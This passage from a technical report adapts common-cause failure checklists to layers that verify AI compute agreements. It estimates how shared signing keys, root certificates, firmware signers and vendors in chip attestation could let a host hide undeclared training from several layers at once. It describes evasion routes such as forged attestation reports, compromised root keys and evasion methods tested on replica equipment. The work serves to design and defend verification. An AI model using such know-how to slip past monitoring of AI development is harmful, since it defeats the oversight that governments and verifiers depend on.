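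The largest change is that input similarity replaces separation. A hidden defect does no harm until a particular input triggers it, so two copies of a program that read the same sensor can fail together even if they are in different buildings. Giving them different sensors may prevent this, even if they share a cabinet. The grade for input similarity depends partly on how many separate input sources each component has.

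| Sub-factor | A | A+ | B | B+ | C | D | E | Share of worst total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | 23,976 | 10,112 | 4,265 | 1,799 | 759 | 135 | 24 | 24% |
| Input similarity | 23,976 | 10,112 | 4,265 | – | 759 | 135 | 24 | 24% |
| Understanding | 7,992 | – | 1,422 | – | 253 | 45 | 8 | 8% |
| Analysis | 7,992 | – | 1,422 | – | 253 | 45 | 8 | 8% |
| Operator interaction | 11,988 | – | 2,132 | – | 379 | 67 | 12 | 12% |
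| Safety culture | 6,993 | – | 1,244 | – | 221 | 39 | 7 | 7% |
| Environmental control | 4,995 | – | 888 | – | 158 | 28 | 5 | 5% |
| Testing | 11,988 | – | 2,132 | – | 379 | 67 | 12 | 12% |
| Total | 99,900 | – | 17,770 | – | 3,161 | 561 | 100 | 100% |
| β (total divided by 100,000) | 0.999 | – | 0.178 | – | 0.032 | 0.0056 | 0.001 | |

The eight shares are whole percentages, and each full step to a better grade divides the score by about 5.6, so the shares and two limits determine the whole table. Shorthill and colleagues argue that diversity and human interaction deserve more weight for software, but they cite no failure data or survey of experts for these numbers. Diversity's share is double what it was in UPM. The share for operator interaction has fallen from 20 to 12 percent, although an A there now adds 0.12 to β instead of 0.06.

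### Eight processors in a reactor trip system

The test system is a nuclear plant's automatic reactor shutdown system, modelled on published information about a Korean design. It has four divisions, each with its own sensors. In each division, two bistable processors compare the sensor readings with a limit and signal a shutdown if the limit is crossed. Logic processors then vote on the results. All eight bistable processors run the same program.

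Shorthill and colleagues scored the hardware on the old form and the software on the new one. These are the grades for a failure of all eight bistable processors:

| Sub-factor | Hardware | Score | Software | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | B+ | 212 | A | 23,976 |
| Separation (hardware) or input similarity (software) | E | 8 | A+ | 10,112 |
| Understanding | A | 1,800 | A | 7,992 |
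| Analysis | D | 25 | D | 45 |
| Operator interaction | C | 173 | C | 379 |
| Safety culture | E | 5 | E | 7 |
| Environmental control | D | 25 | D | 28 |
| Testing | C | 69 | C | 379 |
| Total | | 2,317 | | 42,918 |
| β | | 0.045 | | 0.429 |

More than three-quarters of the hardware score comes from understanding, presumably because Brand automatically gives an A to systems that contain software. Now that software has its own form, this penalty counts the same concern twice. With a D for understanding, the hardware β would be 0.011.

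A processor can also fail together with only its partner in the same division, since the two share sensors. For these pairs, β is 0.123 for hardware and 0.568 for software. Shorthill and colleagues allow a component to belong to several groups at once, each with its own β, and treat whatever remains as independent failure. If Q is the probability that one processor's software fails, the probability that it fails alone is

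(1 − β_all − β_pair) × Q

They put Q at 0.000187, which is itself an estimate from a model of how people introduce and miss software errors. The results for one processor's software are:

- failure of all eight processors: 0.429 × Q ≈ 8.0 × 10⁻⁵
- failure of the pair in one division: 0.568 × Q ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴
- failure of that processor alone: about 5.6 × 10⁻⁷

The software is about 37 times as likely as the hardware to disable all eight processors at once. An engineer could reasonably conclude that a second, different program would protect this system more than better cabinets would, and that conclusion would hold even if the scores had large errors.

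The exact values are harder to defend. The two software betas add up to 0.997. If the assessor had given analysis a C instead of a D for both groups, the sum would have been 1.001, which would mean that the processors' shared failures exceeded their total failures. Shorthill and colleagues mention scaling the betas down until they add up to 1 as a remedy, but the problem arises because the form is used to estimate each beta separately.

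The result for the logic processors is odder. They all run the same program on the same inputs, so they form a single group with a β of 0.568. The other 43 percent of their software failures supposedly affect one processor at a time, compared with 0.3 percent for the bistable processors, whose inputs vary more. Small differences in timing might occasionally make identical programs behave differently, but hardly in 43 percent of failures. The result is odd because β is a sum, in which identical software and inputs together contribute only 0.48, and good grades for culture, analysis and testing keep the rest low. Raising the upper limit to 0.999 doesn't solve this, because a system needs an A for everything to reach it.

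Nobody has compared these betas with software failures in service. Shorthill and colleagues note that shared failures outnumber independent ones, as they had assumed for a system with much redundancy and little diversity. But they had changed the limits and weights to allow for that, so the agreement does not test the method. The method also requires identical components, which would rule out a pair such as a chip and a power meter.

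### Seventy questions for the railways

Alstom, which makes trains and signalling, found the β values from IEC 61508 too high for its redundant systems, according to Govardhan Rao. Work on an alternative began with a search for existing models. In *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (2023), Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat narrowed 2,541 search results to 51 studies containing 20 models. Nine estimate β from failure records, nine from judgements about defences, and two combine methods, including the one by Shorthill's team. They conclude that nobody has yet developed a model for a specific industry, although one of the 20 is for space launch vehicles.

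Four of the nine models that rely on judgement use nearly the same list of factors. Three of those four lists come from IEC 61508, so the agreement between the models is weak evidence that the list is right.

Govardhan Rao and colleagues built their own form by collecting 74 defences from the literature and merging them into 70 questions under ten headings. They kept IEC's 37 questions and added 33, mostly about people and programmable controllers. Twelve of the 70 cover training and experience, including whether the people who write the requirements, install the equipment and inspect it understand common-cause failures. Another question is whether the channels run separately developed software.

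IEC doesn't explain how it set its points, so nobody can work out how many points a new question deserves. Govardhan Rao and colleagues therefore abandoned the points and the four bands. On their form, a yes earns one mark and a no earns none. A heading with less than half its marks adds 10 to a susceptibility total, one with at least half adds 5, and one with full marks adds 1. Then

β = total / (10 × number of headings) × ceiling

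The ceiling comes from the method for space launch vehicles and is 10 percent for an industry with a strong safety culture, 20 percent for a moderate one and 30 percent for a poor one. Because the divisor grows with the number of headings, extra questions cannot push β above the ceiling. With a strong culture, β can range from 1 to 10 percent, close to IEC's 2 to 10 percent for sensors, but a given β on the new form does not correspond to any particular IEC score.

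The test system came from the petrochemical industry and was fictitious. It had three pressure sensors, of which two must work, to protect a plant from overpressure. Govardhan Rao and colleagues answered the 15 questions on separation, 11 with yes and four with "not applicable". For the other headings they assumed half marks on the questions about sensors. One heading got full marks, seven were in the middle and two were low:

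β = (10 × 2 + 5 × 7 + 1 × 1)/100 × 10% = 5.6%

With the same answers, β would be 11.2 percent for a moderate safety culture and 16.8 percent for a poor one, so a single broad judgement can triple the result. Part of that judgement concerns training, which also has its own heading. The form has no correction for voting, although IEC would multiply β by 1.5 for this arrangement of sensors.

Each heading has the same weight however many questions it contains. Environmental control has two questions, so one yes answer moves it from low to medium. Separation has 15 and needs eight yes answers for the same change. The assessor can add questions freely, but each new one reduces the weight of the others under its heading.

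### Thirty railway failures

Govardhan Rao later compared the IEC form with 30 common-cause events that Alstom recorded between 2020 and 2024. Operational problems caused 19 of them, design caused ten and the environment caused one. Five of the 19 involved documentation that was not detailed enough. The IEC form gives operation only 20 percent of the points. Govardhan Rao concludes that the standard's defences don't match the failures that railways have.

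This is a good reason to write more questions about documentation and maintenance. It doesn't support the complaint that IEC's β is too high, because the comparison leaves out single failures, and without those nobody can calculate what fraction of failures was shared. If anything, IEC's β looks too low for an industry in which most shared failures are operational. A system with every point for design and environment but none for operation would score 80, which gives a β of 1 percent for logic and 2 percent for sensors.

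The 30 events were a check on IEC's questions, and the 70-question form has not yet had a pilot study. Govardhan Rao also describes a score table by Park and colleagues (2024), who added defences for newer digital technology to the IEC method and derived their values from failure records at nuclear plants. Their weights at least have some basis in data, though from another industry.

### Starting from an average in oil and gas

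Hauge and colleagues had failure records for the equipment itself, so their checklists start from the average β for a type of equipment, such as 12 percent for shutdown valves, and adjust it for one installation. Four of the six checklists cover different kinds of valve, and two cover detectors. Each groups the causes of joint failure into design, environment, and operation and maintenance. The causes come from the maintenance records and a literature review.

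The user judges how relevant each cause is at the installation and how effective the defences against it are. A weighting procedure converts the judgements into a new β. A calculation much cruder than theirs illustrates the principle. If better specifications removed half of the 45 percent of the shutdown-valve problem that comes from design, and nothing else changed, β would fall to

12% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.45) = 9.3%

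An engineer who uses these forms answers questions about failures that have already happened to similar equipment, so someone assessing a valve does not have to consider circuit boards. Hauge and colleagues also intend engineers to do the assessment for early calculations, repeat it when the design is more detailed, and repeat it again in operation to check that the assumptions still hold. A verification regime would also need repeated assessments, because a host could replace its chips or staff after the first one.

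The method needs an average to start from, which verification layers lack. A list drawn largely from past events may also omit causes that have not yet occurred. This risk is modest for valves, which fail in familiar ways, but serious for a new system.

### Carrying a checklist into a new field

If an old question doesn't fit, whoever is adapting the checklist should work out which risk it addressed before deleting it. Input similarity is a good replacement for separation because different inputs protect two copies of a program from failing together, much as distance protects two pumps. For verification layers, the equivalent may be whether they get their facts from different sources.

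Govardhan Rao and colleagues' form counts "not applicable" as a yes, which can overstate how well a system is defended. Suppose a heading has ten questions, of which eight make no sense for network taps, and the answer to the other two is no. The taps would score eight out of ten and count as moderately well defended. Without the eight irrelevant questions, they would score zero out of two. The problem will grow as a form is used further from its original field, because more of its questions won't apply.

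Adding headings to a checklist can also lower β without making the system safer. In the petrochemical example, an eleventh heading with full marks would reduce β from 5.6 to 5.2 percent, even if its subject were trivial. Anyone adapting a checklist should therefore choose the headings before seeing the system, and justify each one by naming a shared failure it could prevent.

None of the three teams has tested its rewritten form against later failures. The two numerical examples, for the reactor and the pressure sensors, are the developers' own calculations. They show that an engineer can complete the form, but an engineer could also complete one with quite different weights. The oil and gas checklists are the best supported because they draw on real failures of the same equipment.

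Without such tests, people may judge a new form by whether they like its answers. In their review of the 20 models, Govardhan Rao and colleagues observe that companies look for methods with less conservative results because fewer safety requirements mean lower costs. A host under inspection would similarly want a low β, because a lower estimate of dependence would help it argue for fewer or less intrusive layers. The host should therefore not choose the questions or set their weights.

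## What changes when the failure is deliberate

A host that wants to break an agreement can argue for a low β, and it can also study the verification layers and look for a way to hide the violation that defeats several of them. The checklists, designed for equipment such as pumps and valves, don't account for deliberate choices like this. Adding new questions alone would not solve the problem, because the arithmetic behind the checklists assumes accidental failures among similar parts.

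### Misses through a shared element

A verification layer can miss a violation even when its equipment is working, and not every equipment fault causes a miss. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes monitoring devices that send the verifier cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix the content of a record without revealing it. The verifier would notice if the codes stopped arriving, so a host that wanted to blind such a device would also have to make it send plausible false codes, which an accidental fault is very unlikely to do.

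Analysts must also decide how to count an alarm that the host explains away. Cankaya points out that a failed check does not show whether the cause was cheating, a random memory error or a mistake in the evaluation software. If the verifier accepts a false explanation, the violation continues, so it makes sense to count the alarm as a miss.

Let s be the share of one layer's misses that come through an element whose compromise also defeats the other layer. If s is 0.3, then 30 of every 100 misses come through that element, and the other layer misses those violations too. The other 70 have different causes. If a fraction β′ of these also defeats the other layer, and β′ is 0.05, that adds 3.5 shared misses, for a total of 33.5. In general,

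β = s + (1−s)β′

which gives 0.335 in this example. If each layer misses one violation in ten, both miss the same violation 3.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 percent when β is 0.05.

A conventional checklist could supply β′ if the assessor grades the layers as if the shared element were sound. Otherwise the estimate counts that element twice. The result depends much more on s than on the checklist. With s at 0.3, raising β′ from 0.01 to 0.10 raises β only from 0.307 to 0.37, whereas β rises from 0.145 to 0.525 when s goes from 0.1 to 0.5 with β′ at 0.05. An assessor with limited time should look for shared elements before debating the grade for training.

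### The violator chooses the route

When failures are accidental, s is a frequency that engineers could in principle count. A host that knows the design can use the shared route every time, and s then approaches 1.

The same redundant system can be well protected against one threat and almost unprotected against another. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, discuss the 13 root servers that help computers find addresses on the internet. A flood at one site will hardly affect the others, and attacking all 13 buildings would take nearly 13 times the effort of attacking one. Guessing a separate password for each server also multiplies the work. But if every server has the same software defect, an attacker who finds it can enter them all with little extra effort.

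Littlewood and Strigini express this dependence on the method of attack in a formula for two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for hostile activity. For each attack x, let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the probabilities that detectors A and B miss it, and let P(x) be the probability that x is the attack that arrives. If Q_A and Q_B are the detectors' average probabilities of a miss, then

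P(both miss) = Σ P(x) θ_A(x) θ_B(x) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, cov, is positive when attacks that fool one detector tend to fool the other. The formula assumes that the detectors miss any given attack x independently of each other, so the description of x has to include everything that affects both detectors. Littlewood and Strigini note that attackers control the mix of attacks. An attacker can therefore change P(x), and so the averages and the covariance, without touching either detector.

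To apply this to two verification layers, let c be the probability that a host attempting a violation compromises the shared element. If it does, both layers miss the violation. If it does not, each layer independently misses 7 percent of violations.

| c | Each layer misses | s | Both layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.098 | 0.31 | 0.035 |
| 0.2 | 0.256 | 0.78 | 0.204 |
| 0.5 | 0.535 | 0.93 | 0.502 |
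| 0.9 | 0.907 | 0.99 | 0.900 |

As the host uses the shared route more successfully, both s and each layer's miss probability rise. A verifier who raised s to 1 but left each layer's miss probability at 0.1 would conclude that 10 percent of violations get past both layers. The last row shows that the true figure could be 90 percent.

Cankaya warns that attackers can also test their methods in secret on replicas of the verification equipment and use only those that prove reliable. The average miss rate from staged violations could therefore understate how often a host would escape. If a red team tries ten methods equally often, and the layers always catch nine of them but miss the tenth 90 percent of the time, the average miss rate is 9 percent. A host that had done the same tests would use the tenth method and escape 90 percent of the time.

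Secrecy also puts the host at a disadvantage. Cankaya argues that a covert violator must get past every layer on every attempt, while the verifier needs to catch only one violation. If each random audit has a 1 percent chance of exposing a violation, and the audits are independent, the chance that 500 audits all miss it is less than 1 percent. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the host can forge the records behind every audit, the host has at least a 5 percent chance of escaping detection, however many audits the verifier makes.

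The host may also decide that cheating isn't worth the risk. Cankaya uses a rule from cryptography that the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty for being caught must exceed the expected gain. With two independent layers that each miss one violation in ten, the penalty need only be about 1 percent larger than the gain. If c is 0.5, the penalty must be twice the gain, and if c is 0.9, ten times. A shared element can weaken deterrence even when the penalty stays the same.

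All these figures assume the layers work reasonably well when the shared element is sound. Baker and colleagues expect hosts will probably be able to get around the chip-based layers and the external monitoring devices until research makes substantial progress. If two layers each miss 90 percent of violations, they will both miss 81 percent even if fully independent, so estimating β for them would be premature.

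### An override rule

With β′ at 0.05, β exceeds the IEC 61508 form's 10 percent limit for sensors when s is above about 0.05, and the Unified Partial Method's limit of 0.302 when s is above about 0.27. The safety software vendor exida sets its calculation tool to 10 percent by default, according to its guide *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, so an engineer who accepted the default would underestimate β for any s above about 0.05.

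Raising the limit, as Shorthill's team did for software, would not be enough, because a host that can defeat both layers through one element can do so even if the layers have none of the seven other weaknesses.

The formula for β already works as an override rule, because β can never be lower than s, however good the other scores are. If nobody has evidence about how often a determined host would use the shared route, the cautious choice is to set s at 1. Better training would then not lower β, and the verifier would count the two layers as one until somebody removes the shared element or shows that one layer still works when that element is compromised.

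A simpler version takes the larger of s and the β from the form. In the earlier example it gives 0.3 instead of 0.335, which hardly matters, but the gap grows with several shared elements. If one element accounts for 30 percent of a layer's misses and another for 20 percent, with no overlap, the simpler version still gives 0.3. Adding the shares first gives s = 0.5 and β = 0.525.

Any two layers have something in common, so the rule needs a test for which shared elements count. Without one, every pair could fail. Inspectors for both layers may have attended the same university, for example. A reasonable test is whether the assessor can describe, step by step, how compromising the element would hide the same violation from both layers. Nobody could do so for the university without adding something else, such as a recruiter who works for the host. This test will miss routes that nobody has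 thought of, and β′ has to cover those.

When analysts can estimate c, they should put the element in the fault tree instead, as they would a hydraulic unit that powers several valves. If P₀ is the probability that both layers miss while the element is sound, then

P(both miss) = c + (1−c)P₀

With β′ = 0.05 and each layer missing 7 percent of violations by itself, P₀ is 0.0079. If c is 0.03, both layers miss 3.8 percent of violations, almost exactly what the formula with s gave. If a red team finds that the element is easy to compromise and c is actually 0.5, the analyst changes only c, and the share of violations that both layers miss rises to 50 percent. An analyst using β would have to revise s and each layer's miss probability together, and could easily forget one of them.

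### Layers that are not alike

Two redundant parts have the same β only if they fail equally often. Suppose a good layer misses 2 percent of violations and a poor one misses 18 percent. If both miss 1 percent through shared causes, β is 0.5 for the good layer and 0.056 for the poor one.

Engineers who want to use a single β for unlike parts must choose what to multiply it by. One convention is to use the geometric mean of the two probabilities, here √(0.02 × 0.18) = 0.06. Another is to use the smaller probability, 0.02. The table shows the probability of a shared miss under each convention.

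| β | Using the geometric mean | Using the smaller value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0030 | 0.0010 |
| 0.335 | 0.0201 | 0.0067 |
| 1 | 0.0600 | 0.0200 |

The last two results for the geometric mean exceed the good layer's total of 0.02, the same problem as in the earlier example of layers that miss 1 and 20 percent. This happens whenever β is larger than the square root of the smaller probability divided by the larger. For these layers, that threshold is one third. The geometric mean therefore works for the low values of β that engineers normally use, but not for the high values that shared elements can produce.

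The smaller value never gives an impossible result, and its meaning is clear if β is the fraction of the better layer's misses that the other layer shares. When β is low, it gives less weight to shared causes than the geometric mean does. At a β of 0.05, coincidental misses add about 0.003 under either convention, and the total is 0.0060 with the geometric mean and 0.0044 with the smaller value. Analysts who borrow a β from a checklist should use the higher figure, because the checklist does not specify which layer its β describes.

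The assessor can also give each part its own β. Nero (2025), in *An Enhanced Vesely Approach for Common Cause Failure Analysis*, does this for groups of unlike channels that vote, and reports that the combined β falls by 4 to 28 percent in his case studies. This fits the definition better than a single β, but the assessor has to judge more numbers.

Averages hide much of what makes unlike layers useful. Littlewood and Strigini recommend estimating misses separately for each type of attack. The better layer's own misses then set an upper limit for each type, which requires no β at all. These invented figures show how it works:

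| Type of violation | Layer A misses | Layer B misses | Most that both can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Undeclared use of a finished model | 30% | 5% | 5% |

If the two types are equally common, layer A misses 16 percent of violations and layer B misses 12.5 percent. From these averages, the verifier could conclude only that at most 12.5 percent of violations get past both layers. Calculating a limit for each type and averaging the two lowers this to 3.5 percent. A host that knew the figures would choose the second type, which has a limit of 5 percent, so 5 percent is the safer limit.

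Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for designing each layer to be strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. In the best case, one layer catches everything that the other misses. But the violation types have to include every shared route. If a host could blind both layers through one element 60 percent of the time, violations by that route would need their own row, and the limit would rise to at least 60 percent.

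### Whether anyone can put a probability on a deliberate act

Some specialists doubt that c, s or β can mean much against an intelligent opponent. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) criticise the US Department of Homeland Security for treating terrorism like an earthquake or a reactor fault. The department multiplied the probability of an attack by the probability that it would succeed and by its consequences, using experts' estimates for each.

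Brown and Cox argue that an attacker who knows the estimates can make them wrong. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they may be too difficult, and carries out the third. The two attacks the experts ranked highest then have a probability of zero. A published β could mislead a verifier in the same way if it led inspectors to concentrate on one pair of layers and the host to attack another.

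Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may still know more than the defender. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A would succeed 30 percent of the time and attack B 60 percent. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has done nothing. The defender can cut the death toll to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. B looks like the attacker's obvious choice, so a conventional analysis would put all the money into defending against it.

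But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, he uses B 60 percent of the time and otherwise tries A. Defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while dividing the money saves 576,000. The probability that he chooses A could be 0, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on what he can find out. In a follow-up, Brown and Cox argue that analysts who lack the attacker's information may be unable to determine such probabilities. They suggest considering all the possible values and choosing the defence with the best worst case.

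Past records can also mislead. In another of their examples, attacks of type B succeed more often than attacks of type A, both for elite attackers (91 percent against 50) and for ordinary ones (10 percent against 5). Type A still looks more dangerous in the overall record, with a success rate of 46 percent against 11, but only because nearly all the elite attackers chose it. A verifier who pooled the results of skilled and unskilled red teams could misjudge which layers are weak in the same way.

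Littlewood and Strigini defend using probability for deliberate attacks because the defender still doesn't know when an attack will come or whether it will succeed. They compare this with software failures, which can be treated as random because nobody knows which inputs a program will receive, despite an older objection that the same input always produces the same failure. For events that happen only once, they treat probability as strength of belief. They also ask what it could mean to call a system "sufficiently secure" without any judgement of probability.

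Brown and Cox could reply that a sincere belief can still be a poor guide to an opponent's choice. They cite research in which experts predicted the actions of countries and political leaders slightly less accurately than random guessing. Littlewood and Strigini concede part of this, since they think statistical extrapolation is close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments, the violators that matter most here.

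The best reply to Brown and Cox is that their own method also needs estimates. Their example starts from success rates of 30 and 60 percent that both sides accept, and somebody has to judge the limits of any set of possible values. A verifier who leaves β out and simply multiplies the layers' miss probabilities is still estimating β as zero, which is usually a worse estimate than a range based on the design.

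The two views are easier to reconcile if the verifier separates which route the host chooses from whether that route works. Brown and Cox give good reason not to predict the choice. A route's probability of success depends more on the equipment and the people operating it, and red teams can test each route. The verifier can therefore estimate a range for each route's probability of success and plan for the worst route.

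Such a range can be enough to choose between designs. Suppose c is between 0.05 and 0.5, and the verifier can either halve each layer's own misses or remove the shared element, but not both. With the earlier figures, halving the misses leaves a joint-miss probability between 0.053 and 0.50. Removing the shared element lowers it to 0.008, which is better for any c above about 0.005, so two experts who disagree tenfold about c should still recommend removing the element.

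Littlewood and Strigini think analysts should use probabilities this way, to find conclusions that hold over a wide range of values. Even for accidental failures, Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) say in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* that calculated results are a basis for comparing designs, not true values. A government deciding whether to rely on the existing layers needs more than a comparison. Its decision could depend on whether the chance of an undetected violation is 5 percent or 50 percent, and a checklist cannot narrow that range.

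## Questions about shared keys and shared vendors

To apply the override rule, an assessor looks for elements whose compromise would hide the same violation from two layers. Signing keys are a good place to start because several proposed layers rely on records that a device signs, and whoever holds the device's key can sign false records. The old checklists have no questions about keys, even though two chips on different continents can depend on one company to vouch for them.

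### How remote attestation works

In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs, and a verifier can check that statement from a distance. The chip signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation.

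Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process for NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip. Only the chip's own security hardware can read it.
2. NVIDIA issues a certificate for the matching public key. A higher NVIDIA key signs that certificate, a still higher one vouches for that key, and the chain ends at a root key that vouches for itself.
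3. When the chip starts, it checks the signature on its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. It then combines its secret with hashes of the firmware to produce an attestation key. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
4. The chip uses the attestation key to sign a report with 64 measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings. The report also includes a random number from the verifier, so the host cannot pass off an old report as new.
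5. The verifier follows the certificates up to the root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case a tampered driver has supplied a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain is no longer valid.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes in signed files. If they match, the chip is running firmware that NVIDIA approved.

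A customer can leave the final checks to NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, its Remote Attestation Service fetches the reference values, makes the comparison and returns a signed result.

AMD's system for server processors is similar. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a root key that certifies a key for each processor family, which certifies a key for each chip and firmware version. The processor's signed report has a 64-byte field that software on the processor can fill with any data. The field can hold the hash of a much longer document, such as a log of how the host used its chips, in which case the signature also covers that document.

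Asad and colleagues point out that attestation proves which code the processor loaded, but not that the code is correct. A signed log can therefore be false, so a verifier who relies on one must also examine the program that wrote it.

### Where two layers can depend on the same key or company

A single compromise could be enough to falsify both a usage log and a training record if chips from one maker sign both. In the usage log, each chip records its working hours. The training record contains hashes of the data, code and intermediate versions of a model. A verifier might count these as two layers because a host would have to falsify both to conceal a training run.

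If the same chip signs both records, anyone who extracts its key can forge both for that chip. The danger is limited because a large training run uses thousands of chips, so the host would need thousands of keys. A key higher in the chain is much more valuable, because its holder can certify as many false chips as the violation requires. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that nothing in the design prevents a manufacturer and a spy agency from colluding to issue valid attestations. Asad and colleagues report that researchers have shown they could forge attestation reports on one early generation of AMD's chips.

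Different products from one company can also depend on the same services. A wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, describes a single NVIDIA service that supplies the reference values used to identify untampered AI chips, network cards and switches. A usage log from an AI chip and a network tap built into an NVIDIA card measure different things, but both could depend on NVIDIA for their keys, firmware and reference values.

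Having a second company do the checking may not help. Intel offers a service that can verify NVIDIA chips locally, without sending the evidence to NVIDIA. The local verifier still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA, so if these are false, Intel's result will be too.

A second vendor inside the same machine can even add a weakness, because an attacker can choose between two companies' products and may need to defeat only one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which a remote party checks a report from an Intel processor together with one from an NVIDIA chip. The two checks are linked because the software that controls the NVIDIA chip runs in the processor's protected environment. Gu and colleagues warn that a compromise of that environment effectively undermines the AI chip's protection too.

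### The rewritten questions

The questions below replace the old ones on separation and diversity. For signed records, a person with the authority to sign for both layers is like a fire that spreads from one pump to another, and a part or program that both layers contain is like a shared design defect. Nobody has tested these illustrative questions on a real verification regime.

| Question | Answer that earns full credit | Evidence to request | Where it counts |
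|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sign for each layer? | Nobody can sign for both, and the host can sign for neither | A list of all signing keys, their holders and where they are stored; fresh signed reports from sample devices | Override rule |
| Does one root key stand behind both layers? | No; each has its own root, and the host cannot compel both holders | Complete certificate chains; witnessed records of how the holders created the roots | Override rule |
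| Who can issue firmware updates? | Different parties for each layer, or several parties who must sign together | The update rules in the start-up code; a trial in which devices reject an update with too few signatures | Override rule |
| Who supplies the reference values? | The verifier works them out, or each layer has its own source | Source code from which the verifier can build the firmware and obtain the same hash | Override rule |
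| Who reports that a certificate is no longer valid? | A separate service for each layer, or a list that the verifier keeps | A test with a certificate that its issuer has withdrawn | Score |
| Do the vendors share a fabricator, a licensed design, a memory standard or a software library? | Not in any part that signs, stores or checks evidence | Lists of parts, licences and software; detailed examination of randomly chosen devices | Score, unless the assessor can trace one compromise through both layers |

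**Who can sign.** The answer depends on the host. Suppose two rival states agree to limit training, and both use chips from a company based in one of them. That state might be able to order the company to sign false reports, while the other would have to steal a key or bribe someone. The probability of compromise therefore differs between the two states even though their chips and certificates are the same, so an assessor should answer this question separately for each host.

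The inspector should also ask which type of key signs AMD's reports. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD can give a cloud provider keys whose certificates do not identify individual chips. Some providers prefer this for privacy. Both types of key show that genuine AMD hardware signed the report, but an inspector who wants to match each log to a particular chip needs the type that identifies the chip.

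**Root keys.** Adding a second certificate does not always add a second root of trust. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that customers can add their own certificate chains to BlueField-3, one of its network products. An agreement could use this option to give the device an identity that NVIDIA did not issue. But NVIDIA's hardware and firmware would still produce the measurements, so false firmware could defeat both chains. Full credit requires that one layer's reports remain reliable even if somebody compromises the other layer's root.

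Components from different brands can also share a root. Gu and colleagues found that a Microchip controller can check the firmware of NVIDIA's chips at start-up. NVIDIA (2025) states that all such external controllers have certificates that lead back to an NVIDIA root, and that it does not support alternatives. A list of suppliers would include both companies but would not reveal the shared root.

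**Firmware updates.** Anyone who can issue firmware for both layers can make genuine chips sign false records without stealing a key. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) describes the same danger in cars, where a compromised signing system could put malicious but validly signed firmware into large numbers of vehicles.

A list of past updates is weak evidence here because it includes only what the signers chose to record. Testing sample devices is better because it shows which updates the devices will accept. The inspector should also check whether the host can reinstall old firmware with a known weakness. AMD's reports include a field that gives the oldest firmware version the processor can be rolled back to.

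Even an unrecorded firmware update should change the hashes in the chip's report, so the verifier could detect it by comparing them with reference values. That protection disappears if the company that signed the false firmware also publishes the reference values. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier and the host could create these values together by simulating an honest start-up on hardware that protects both sides' secrets. Building the firmware from published source code would be easier, but Gu and colleagues found that most of the relevant NVIDIA software is closed-source.

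**Withdrawn certificates.** This question belongs in the score because a service that fails to report that a key is no longer valid helps the host only if the host also has that key. But if both layers share the service, both could keep accepting a key that is known to be stolen, so separate services deserve some points.

**Shared suppliers.** Brand names are a poor guide to the components inside a product. AMD's security processor uses a core licensed from Arm, while Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's as based on RISC-V, an open standard. An assessor could give some credit for that difference. If a third company built a network tap around the same Arm core, the tap and AMD's processor would share a design despite their different brands.

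A shared fabricator will usually belong in the score. To hide a violation from both layers, someone at the factory would have to alter two different chip designs without anyone noticing. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said many people at the company would normally know about a design change and several would have to approve it. This is less reassuring if the factory is under the authority of the host's government.

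A shared memory standard also belongs in the score in most cases. It matters if the chips rely on memory outside their protected area, because the same weakness in how they use it could affect both. A shared software library can be more serious. If both layers use the same library to check signatures, and an error makes it accept a false one, the assessor can trace both missed detections to that error, so the library falls under the override rule. If the layers share only a library that draws charts for the inspectors, the checklist hardly needs a question about it.

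The experiments with separately written programs suggest that layers from different vendors should get substantial credit but should not be assumed independent. The wording "in any part that signs, stores or checks evidence" limits the last question to those parts, so two layers can get full credit even if they have the same power supply.

### What the evidence can and cannot show

An inspector can check certificates and signed reports fairly easily. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in its verification results, including the driver and firmware versions, whether the random number matches, and whether the measurements agree with the reference values. An inspector could request these results for every chip. They would show whether the host is running approved firmware, but not how well the approvers guard their keys.

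Hardware is more expensive to check, so inspectors would examine a sample. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest testing perhaps one finished device in a thousand, including detailed images of the chip. If an attacker slips 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance that at least one is in the sample is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

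This calculation works for devices that differ from the approved design. If the weakness is in the design itself, every device in the sample will contain it and still pass the comparison. Two layers with the same licensed design could then both pass inspection perfectly and still share the weakness. Only a review of the design could reveal it, and Gu and colleagues show how hard such a review is when the maker publishes little.

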